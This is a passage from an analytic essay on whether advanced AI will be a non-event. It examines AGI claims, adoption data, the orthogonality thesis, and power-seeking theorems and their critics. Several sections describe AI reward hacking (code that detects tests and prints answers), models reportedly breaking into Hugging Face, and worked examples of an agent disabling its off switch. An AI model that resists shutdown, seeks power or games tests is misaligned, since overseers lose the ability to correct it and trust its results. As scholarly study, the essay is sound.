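Claims that AGI has arrived raise the same difficulty. Duignan (2026), in *Chapter 8 AGI-ism*, quotes a *Nature* article declaring that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", as quoted by Reece (2026), in *Reaching AGI*. Mondaq adds that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold. The Mondaq article proposes four thresholds, from reasoning to moral behaviour, and in its view AI has reached only the first. Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced AGI's arrival in a post that also gave the number of Nvidia systems used to train the model, so his claim is hard to separate from advertising.

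For a while, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI attached specific consequences to AGI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) describes the version revised in October 2025. If an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to some of OpenAI's confidential research. In April 2026 the companies replaced these conditions with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue sharing and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to the models. By the time executives were announcing AGI, an announcement no longer affected payments between the two companies.

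AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argued in May 2025 that declaring AGI would not be "an actionable event". It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was impossible to miss and had immediate effects. It argues that whether an AI system transforms anything depends on what people later build around it, so they could recognise AGI only in retrospect. This argument works well against loose definitions of AGI such as Brockman's, but less well against the joint statement's strong AGI, which includes the ability to adapt to new work. Today's systems need so much help because they lack that ability.

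### A singularity that feels ordinary

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman described a very large change that people would experience calmly. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, adding that so far it was much less strange than one might expect. He predicted systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do useful physical work in 2027. He expected people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, but thought the 2030s would probably be wildly different from any earlier time, with whole classes of jobs disappearing.

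Altman explains the calm by saying that people quickly get used to things. They are amazed when AI writes a good paragraph, and soon they are asking when it will write a good novel. He runs a company that benefits if the public finds its products both momentous and unthreatening, and the essay gives little evidence for its dates. His point about psychology is still plausible, and it implies that a lack of astonishment is a bad measure of how much has changed. Y2K had already shown this by exposing a hidden dependence on computers.

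Huxiu suggests how general AI might arrive unnoticed. A company reorganises its work around AI and lets go of the staff who could do it the old way. The remaining employees lose their old skills, and eventually the company can't operate without the system. This could happen without an announcement from any laboratory. A Google DeepMind study described in Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como ‘momento ChatGPT’* (2026) also predicts a series of social changes rather than a single leap, and recommends tracking them closely because people might otherwise notice them only afterwards.

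### What the economy shows so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months in 2025 and 2026. At half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. However, new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate, and a firm can answer yes whether one employee is experimenting with AI or the whole business has been reorganised around it.

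Large companies are further ahead in using AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. These are managers' own estimates, and a firm that is reorganising may be paying for the change before it benefits. The lack of growth could therefore mean either that AI is slow to affect earnings or that it is disappointing.

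Software is a better place to look, because programmers took up AI early and face few regulations. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared coding activity with finished software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, check it and persuade people to use it. If so much of the gain is lost between code and product in the most favourable industry, even more could be lost elsewhere. But a 30 per cent increase in releases would be remarkable for most technologies.

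Evidence from the labour market is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who study payroll records, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. The gap could have causes other than AI, such as reduced hiring at technology firms that had recruited too many people. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan summarise, observed in the spring that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Both findings can be true, because a firm that stops hiring beginners can keep everyone else, and young people are too small a part of the workforce to move the national figures much.

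### How large people expect it to be

Few specialists expect the eventual effect to be small. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, asked its panel to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. The median expert chose a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity or the car. In the Asterisk statement, both camps agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and the AI Futures Project expects it to become more important than any previous technology.

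People who work on AI have motives for thinking it important, and experts on a technology often overrate it, so their agreement is modest evidence. But it shows that premise 2 has little support among the best-known defenders of gradual change, even though people often cite them in favour of that premise.

### Telling slow from small

The present figures can't settle the question. Suppose one technology will eventually raise a country's output by 40 per cent, and after five years has had a twentieth of its effect. Another will raise output by only 2.5 per cent, and has already had four fifths of its effect. Both have raised output by 2 per cent so far, so an economist would need evidence other than output to tell them apart.

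| What to watch | If the effect is large but slow | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use and spending per user | Keep rising for years | Level off once the novelty passes |
| Firms that redesign their work around AI | Pull ahead of similar firms that add AI to old routines | Do no better than the others |
| Finished software | Releases and downloads begin to catch up with coding | The gap stays as wide as it is now |
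| Work with few legal or safety barriers | Changes well before medicine or banking | Changes little, despite the freedom to do so |

The most informative comparison is between redesigned and unchanged firms, because electricity's effect would have appeared there before it reached the national statistics. This comparison is easy to get wrong, because well-managed firms are more likely to reorganise and more likely to prosper anyway. Researchers would need to compare firms that were doing equally well beforehand, or branches of one firm that made the change at different times.

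People who predict a slow transformation also need to say how long they would wait for it. If AI is allowed the roughly 40 years that the dynamo took, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, nobody could call it a disappointment until about 2062. But firms that redesign their work should show an advantage much sooner. If they still had none by the early 2030s, with capable systems cheap and widely available, a small effect would be a better explanation than a slow one.

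## Intelligence without motivation

People who expect a non-event must also show that AI, however much it changes society, will do no harm unless somebody misuses it. Their case begins with premise 3, that ability does not bring motivation. Steven Pinker is the premise's best-known defender. Most of his argument is convincing, but it is not enough to show that the singularity will be a non-event.

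### Being smart and wanting something

In the 2018 extract in Popular Science, Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". Intelligence finds the means, and the goal comes from somewhere else. One chemist may want to cure malaria and an equally clever one may want to poison a rival, and their knowledge of chemistry does not determine which goal each has. In the conversation that Walker hosted, Pinker traced this separation of intelligence from goals to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

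Pinker thinks people find it hard to accept that intelligence and motivation are separate because natural selection gave humans both intelligence and a taste for dominance. He attributes that taste to a circuit in the brain of one primate species, not to intelligence itself. He thinks a designed system could just as easily think like the shmoos in the American comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

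The possibility of intelligence without motivation refutes the claim that a machine must start wanting power once it is clever enough. It is a weaker guide to what will happen, because two things that can exist separately may still usually occur together. A car's mechanics don't determine its colour, yet most new cars are white, black or grey because makers and buyers choose those colours.

Pinker defines intelligence in terms of pursuing a goal, so in his view an intelligent machine must have goals. He claims only that they need not resemble ours. The argument for a non-event goes further, since it describes a machine with no motivation.

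David Deutsch, Pinker's partner in the conversation, thinks a machine cannot be both creative and obedient. He imagined somebody in 1900 building a machine to find new ways of generating electricity. Nobody then could have guessed that part of the answer was uranium, and a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine might need unlimited knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and would need values it could change.

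Pinker seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. An inventor can switch from steam to sunlight, and change her mind about which experiments are promising, while still wanting electricity. She has changed her instrumental goals, which she pursues as means to something else, but kept her final goal, which she pursues for its own sake.

### One thesis, two conclusions

Nick Bostrom, who fears superhuman AI, separates intelligence from goals just as firmly. His orthogonality thesis, from the 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. (Orthogonal lines are perpendicular, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.) The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the whole world, including people, into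 paperclips.

Pinker infers from the separation of intelligence and motivation that a machine need not want to dominate us, and Bostrom infers that it need not care about us. The inferences are sound and compatible, because a brilliant shmoo and a brilliant paperclip maker are both possible. The separation doesn't determine which of them a company is more likely to build, which depends on how machines get their goals.

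In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, an online discussion of one of Pinker's debates, a commenter suggests that he may not have read about the orthogonality thesis, which is an odd complaint because Pinker defends much the same idea. The critics make a stronger point when they mention instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. Pinker mostly argues against machines that want power for its own sake, but *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a scenario from *AI 2027* that doesn't require such a desire. In it, an AI is covering the prairies with factories and solar panels, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in the way.

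Pinker also makes a claim that is hard to reconcile with his premise that goals are extraneous to intelligence. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system which pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid", but on his premise an odd goal is no sign of stupidity. He could reply that he means a failure of understanding, since a clever machine would realise that whoever asked for paperclips did not want to be turned into them. It surely would, but a competent swindler also understands exactly what his victims want without wanting it himself. A machine that understands us will behave well only if it also has the goal of doing what we mean, and by Pinker's account intelligence does not supply goals.

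### Reasoning about goals

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to separating intelligence from motivation. They argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching whatever goal one has.

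The difference matters because human minds can also think about ethics. A machine that surpassed us in every domain would also surpass us in ethical thinking, and Müller and Cannon expect it to notice that killing everybody to make paperclips is wrong. They imagine a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. People who fear AI readily suppose that such a machine might realise it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't go on to realise that killing people is bad.

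The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think well about ethics and still have no reason to change its goal. To decide whether saving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard of comparison. Since its current goal is still to make paperclips, it compares the two by how many paperclips each would produce, and switching to ecosystems would nearly always produce fewer.

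Häggström describes one kind of exception. Suppose a stronger AI offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine rewrites its goal, and threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The machine would then give up its goal, because doing so would produce more paperclips than refusing.

As for the missing moral thoughts, Häggström points out that intelligence also helps a thinker avoid false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", then "killing people is bad" is false when the killing doesn't change the number of wins.

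Müller and Cannon could still be right if "bad" has a meaning that does not depend on anyone's goals. According to Häggström, this would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent machine can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If each had an even chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible, in which case a moral machine might replace us with something that generates pleasure more efficiently.

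Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, in which machines that revise their goals would settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they started. This may describe today's language models better, since nobody has written a single final goal into them.

People who expect a non-event can't both use Müller and Cannon's argument and accept premise 3. If enough intelligence led a machine to morality and made it act morally, ability would bring motivation. That motivation would be welcome, but the reassurance would then come from the machine's good character rather than its lack of motivation.

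### Four things people call motivation

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "motivation", which people apply to at least four different things.

A felt desire is an experience, such as a thirsty person's longing for water. A final goal is whatever a system pursues for itself. Goal-directed behaviour means changing the means so as to reach the same outcome, whether or not the system feels anything. The remaining use is technical, and comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Some games give no points until the player has found a key and carried it to a distant door, so a program that tries moves at random hardly ever scores and learns nothing. Designers can help by adding a bonus for surprises:

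reward for a move = points from the game + b × error in predicting what the move would do

The program receives a bonus for its prediction errors, scaled by a number b that the designers choose. Because familiar places stop producing errors, the program tends to go where it hasn't been. Researchers call this bonus "intrinsic motivation", but it is a term in a formula, and a programmer can remove it by setting b to zero. In a 2018 experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues, a virtual television showing random pictures badly slowed the progress of a program with this bonus through a maze, because the pictures never became predictable.

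Five systems show how far these four can come apart.

| | Felt desire | Final goal | Goal-directed behaviour | Curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | A temperature, which its owner sets | Barely | No |
| Calculator | No | None | No | No |
| Chess program | No sign of one | Winning, which its programmers chose | Yes, on the board | Not normally |
| Language model that only predicts text | No good evidence | None that is obvious | Only in the characters it writes about | No |
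| Agent told to finish a task | No good evidence | Disputed | Yes, by many means | Sometimes, in training |

Pinker uses the thermostat as an example of a system with a goal, which is to reduce the gap between the current temperature and the desired one. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heating for longer. It will never close the window, because it can only switch the heating on and off. A chess program has far more options and finds new ones for every position, but they are all legal moves, so it will never try to win by distracting its opponent. An agent that can write programs, search the internet and send messages is not limited to such a narrow set of actions.

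The argument for a non-event works only if machines lack goal-directed behaviour. Premise 4 is that a system without motivation does harm only if someone misuses it, but a lack of feelings doesn't guarantee this. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, although their flight software had no feelings and nobody had misused it. The crashes happened after the software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down in response to false sensor readings, even as the pilots pulled up.

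The argument has to change the meaning of "motivation" halfway through. If the word means felt desire, premise 3 may well be true of today's machines, but it doesn't support premise 4. If the word means goal-directed behaviour, premise 4 is more plausible, but that premise doesn't apply to the agents that companies now sell.

Premise 3 may also understate the link between ability and the pursuit of goals. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), says that the models best at translating and writing sonnets are also best at "fuzzy" skills such as agency, executive function and working over long periods. Being able to pursue a goal is different from having one, but the same instruction has larger consequences when the machine that receives it can work for a week.

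### Machines that do not care

Some philosophers would object to the thermostat's place in the table. They think a thing has goals only if something matters to it, and that nothing matters to a thermostat, which doesn't suffer if its owner's pipes freeze. John Haugeland made this complaint in 1979 when he wrote that computers don't "give a damn". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who similarly thinks that people who worry about AI overlook how hard it would be to build "sentient volitional intelligence".

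The argument may be right about what deserves to be called a goal. That question matters a great deal for whether anyone could wrong a machine, but less for whether a machine could hurt us. Even if only a creature that cares can have goals, and we need another word for what the 737's software was doing, the software was just as dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, say in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* (2026) objects that whether a machine wants things affects what we should predict, and that much of the book's argument only makes sense if machines will awaken.

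Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we can predict Stockfish will rescue a threatened queen without first settling whether it has feelings. The objection is stronger outside the game. A person who badly wants to win might also cheat, sulk or practise all night, and Stockfish will do none of these. To expect such behaviour from a machine, we need evidence that it pursues its goal outside the situation it was built for. Consciousness might lead a machine to do that, but so might training on a wide range of tasks.

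Language models are harder to classify because they can write as if they had any given desire. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, a chatbot that begs someone not to switch it off is continuing a kind of conversation common in science fiction. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists, who hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour.

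The two approaches can disagree about a chatbot that plays the same helpful character in every conversation. An interpretationist may say that the chatbot wants to help, while someone who favours the role-play view will say that only the character does. Neither answer is very reassuring once the chatbot can act. Shanahan and colleagues warned that a system that merely plays at self-preservation could still do serious harm if it had access to tools such as email.

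### Where the goals come from

An AI system can behave as if it had a desire without anyone programming one into it. Developers and users supply goals in at least three ways.

Training can reward the pursuit of an outcome. Suppose a developer wants a model that repairs software. The training program gives the model a faulty piece of code and lets it make sixteen attempts. It then tests each result and adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If the model succeeded more often when it carried on after an error message, it becomes more persistent, although nobody wrote an instruction to persist. Training also rewards any code that passes the tests, which may not be what the developer wanted. For example, code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers gets the same reward as a real repair.

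The way AI systems are trained weakens Pinker's contrast between designed machines and evolved animals. Soares told Persuasion that developers grow these systems, and that we should perhaps think of them as more like a strange alien organism than a traditional computer program. Like natural selection, training strengthens whatever works without anyone having to understand why.

But the comparison with evolution also helps Pinker. Developers choose the tasks and rewards, much as dog breeders choose which puppies to keep, and breeders have produced animals far gentler than wolves. A model trained to repair code has never had to fight a rival for food, so Pinker's reason for not expecting it to crave status like a primate largely holds. However, the fact that nobody designed a model to want something doesn't show that it won't pursue it, since breeders have also produced dogs with bad hips,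 which nobody wanted.

Users can also give a model a goal in a single sentence. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Fareed Zakaria's explanation of why OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The models had been given a difficult cybersecurity problem and trained to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, qualities most employers would want. Zakaria says these qualities led them to search doggedly for ways to succeed. He is a journalist interpreting other people's reports, but his explanation doesn't assume that the models wanted anything before they received the task.

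The third source is the software around the model. A language model on its own produces text and stops. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a loop that gives the model the task, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, gives it the result, and prompts it again until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Even if each answer is only a prediction of what a competent worker would do next, the model and the loop together compare the present state of the work with the desired one and act to reduce the difference.

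Pinker, following Norbert Wiener, explains purpose in almost the same way. In his 2019 essay he describes it as the control of operations to change the world, "guided by discrepancies between its current state and a goal state". By his account, an agent in such a loop has a purpose, which it got without natural selection.

### Tools instead of agents

If developers and users put the goals in, they could also leave them out. Pinker told Deutsch that we would be "best off building AIs as tools rather than as agents or rivals". Several people who take the dangers of AI more seriously than Pinker does have worked out what this might involve.

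Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. A very capable tool could likewise set out a plan and its likely results for a person to accept or ignore.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others might build new services. Together they could do everything people want from a general intelligence, without a single agent that pursues its own aims. This is close to Pinker's picture of intelligence as a collection of gadgets.

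In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. People could also use the system to guard against harm from an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent took a step, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the step if the estimate was too high.

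These designs support the modest version of premise 3, since they describe very capable systems with few or no goals. But users pay for agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools commercially because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He thought they would also learn better, because they could choose which experiments to run and which data to study. A company that has to read and approve every suggestion from its AI saves much less labour than one that lets the AI do the job. McKinsey's survey found that many large firms are already expanding their use of agents.

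A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Anyone with access to a system that answers questions can keep asking it what to do next and have a simple program carry out the answers. Karnofsky's route planner starts navigating a self-driving car once somebody connects it to the steering. A tool therefore stays a tool only while everyone with access leaves it unconnected, and that rule would need enforcement. Drexler's limits on time and resources may be easier to keep, because a firm can give an agent a budget and a deadline and still save most of the labour.

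In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most doom scenarios, including the paperclip maker, are "preposterous". But according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He now lists AI agents without adequate constraints among the risks he takes seriously, alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

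## Self-protection and power-seeking as means to other goals

The agents that companies now sell pursue goals, whether or not they feel anything. A machine may do better at an ordinary task, such as repairing a program or booking a trip, by staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing interference, even if it doesn't value these things for themselves. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is the main answer to someone who expects a non-event and could object that machines with ordinary goals threaten no one.

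### Drives that nobody installed

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He expected that a sufficiently advanced robot, built without special precautions, would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without its programmers asking for them, because it cannot win games while switched off and can analyse more positions with more computers.

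Today's chess programs don't protect themselves or seek power, because they can only make legal moves. Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that can work out that people might switch it off and can act to prevent this.

Nick Bostrom broadened the argument in 2012, in the same paper as his orthogonality thesis. He listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the final goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would calculate no more digits after a shutdown, and few if someone changed its goal to writing poetry. Greater intelligence, better chips and more electricity would all help it calculate more. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these five things. He later warned that such a machine might treat people as possible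 threats and as a source of materials.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many if not all of these goals are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. Much of the later debate has therefore been about power.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Like Pinker, they traced that drive to evolution. They thought an AI system would have a survival instinct only if somebody built one in.

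In the online debate that followed, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and which works near a person who might switch it off. If the robot can disable that person, its best plan is to do so, however unlikely that person is to switch it off. This doesn't require a survival instinct or a wish for power, because the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, as Russell put it in a book that year.

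LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more later.

Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 point to the robot, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it blocks the switch, so it blocks the switch. Now suppose the designers subtract 0.05 points for blocking. Blocking is then worth 0.95, so the robot leaves the switch alone. As LeCun expected, the problem is easy to fix once someone has thought of the solution.

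The repair can also fail. If the chance of an interruption rises to 10 per cent, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90, so the robot disables it and accepts the penalty. It might also lock the kitchen door, which the designers forgot to penalise. LeCun was right that no survival instinct appears by itself, but the robot doesn't need one to resist being switched off, as Russell argued. They still disagreed about how reliably engineers would supply the restraints.

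### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Russell chose his robot's goal to make a point, so his example can't show that most goals would have the same effect. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether the worry about power-seeking comes only from imagining machines as people.

In a small example of their argument, a machine can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows how much the machine values any of the four, so we draw each value independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four, even though the calculation gives survival no value of its own. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times out of 100.

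The theorem does not need random draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18, which is again three quarters. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that when the possibilities after one choice include a copy of the possibilities after another, at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

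They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a situation *s* like this:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over possible goals of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the most reward that a machine with a given goal can collect from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the machine is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a machine in permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. One that can move straight to any of three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

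The proof assumes that the machine knows its environment completely, always follows the best possible plan, and cares about the future. If the three outcomes lie at the end of a corridor, a machine that cares only about the next moment compares shutdown with the corridor and is equally likely to choose either. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, because trained systems rarely find the best plan. Turner also acknowledges in the thesis that nobody yet has a formal understanding of whether power-seeking machines tend to disempower others.

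Training also shapes a system's goals, so they are not random draws. If a developer rewards a model thousands of times for stopping when told to, it will probably value stopping more. The three-quarters figure in the example reflects our ignorance of the machine's goal, so it doesn't predict how many real machines would resist shutdown. The real share could be lower or higher. A model rewarded only for finished work has a reason to keep running until it finishes, so three quarters may be too low for that kind of goal.

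### Dreamland

David Thorstad, who also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, objects to this way of counting outcomes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines replacing the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the machine can never leave. It might, for example, count sheep in a different way in each state. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on still leads to three outcomes, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times out of four. By the earlier reasoning, most machines would then choose Dreamland over staying on.

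Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept the result, the danger has an easy solution. If they reply that a clever machine would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, they concede that counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what the machine will do. That reply seems right, and it weakens the theorem as a guide to real systems. But the objection doesn't defeat Russell's argument about the robot, which couldn't fetch coffee in Dreamland.

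Thorstad also objects to the idea that a machine with safe values must have been lucky. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. He thinks the same is true of a machine with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data. The theorem does not address the point in dispute, which is whether developers can reliably provide these.

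### Useful to have, worth pursuing

A more basic objection is that something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that a billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time more. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a technological revolution, because it would delay the milk. Defenders sometimes answer that a superintelligence could gain resources with little trouble. Gallow replies that trouble is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes knowledge of the machine's desires that nobody is supposed to have.

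To test Bostrom's claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He proves that for any two plans, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This is consistent with the three quarters above because staying on is the first step of three plans, each as likely as shutdown to be the best. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. She will probably wait, because she would take today's prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones.

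So one version of the thesis holds, since Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow also finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get a particular prize. If the value she places on each possible result is drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three, because she gets the better of two draws instead of a single draw.

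*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the last of these biases, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. That may be correct about what counts as irrational, but a machine that looks ahead could still resist a change to its goal because it predicts that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

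Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. The bias towards having more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she lives. Because roulette can lead to more decisions, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play. A world without people might also offer a machine fewer choices, because many of the decisions anyone faces arise from dealing with other agents. Gallow also distinguishes being more likely than the alternatives from being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever pick either.

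Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. This result depends on how he spreads probability over possible desires, and in particular on treating the value of each outcome as independent of the others. Real goals usually give similar values to similar outcomes. If the three outcomes of staying on were so alike that the machine always valued them equally, the odds in the earlier example would fall from three in four to one in two. In replies to comments on a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked his critics which one they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who talks about "most goals", but it doesn't show that his distribution describes trained machines well.

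### When more power is always better

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis than Gallow and Thorstad. He compares positions by the range of probabilities an agent could give to different outcomes. If one position offers the whole range that another does and more, a rational agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a machine that keeps running can either act or stay idle, and staying idle leads to roughly what would have happened without it.

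These results require almost no knowledge of the agent's goals, but they seldom apply to real choices, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving the rest with a sixth each. The table shows the agent's chance of a good outcome.

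| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with three of the four | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent content with only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching the best. Neither position is more powerful overall, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing how easy it is to please.

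The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which would help with nearly any goal. Whether a machine would seek it depends on its chance of success and on what it would have otherwise. Suppose complete control is worth 1 to a machine and a failed attempt is worth 0. If cooperating with people already gets it 0.9, an attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If cooperation gets it 0.1, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict little in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for complete control, and more in a world where one machine has a good chance of it.

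### From some power to catastrophe

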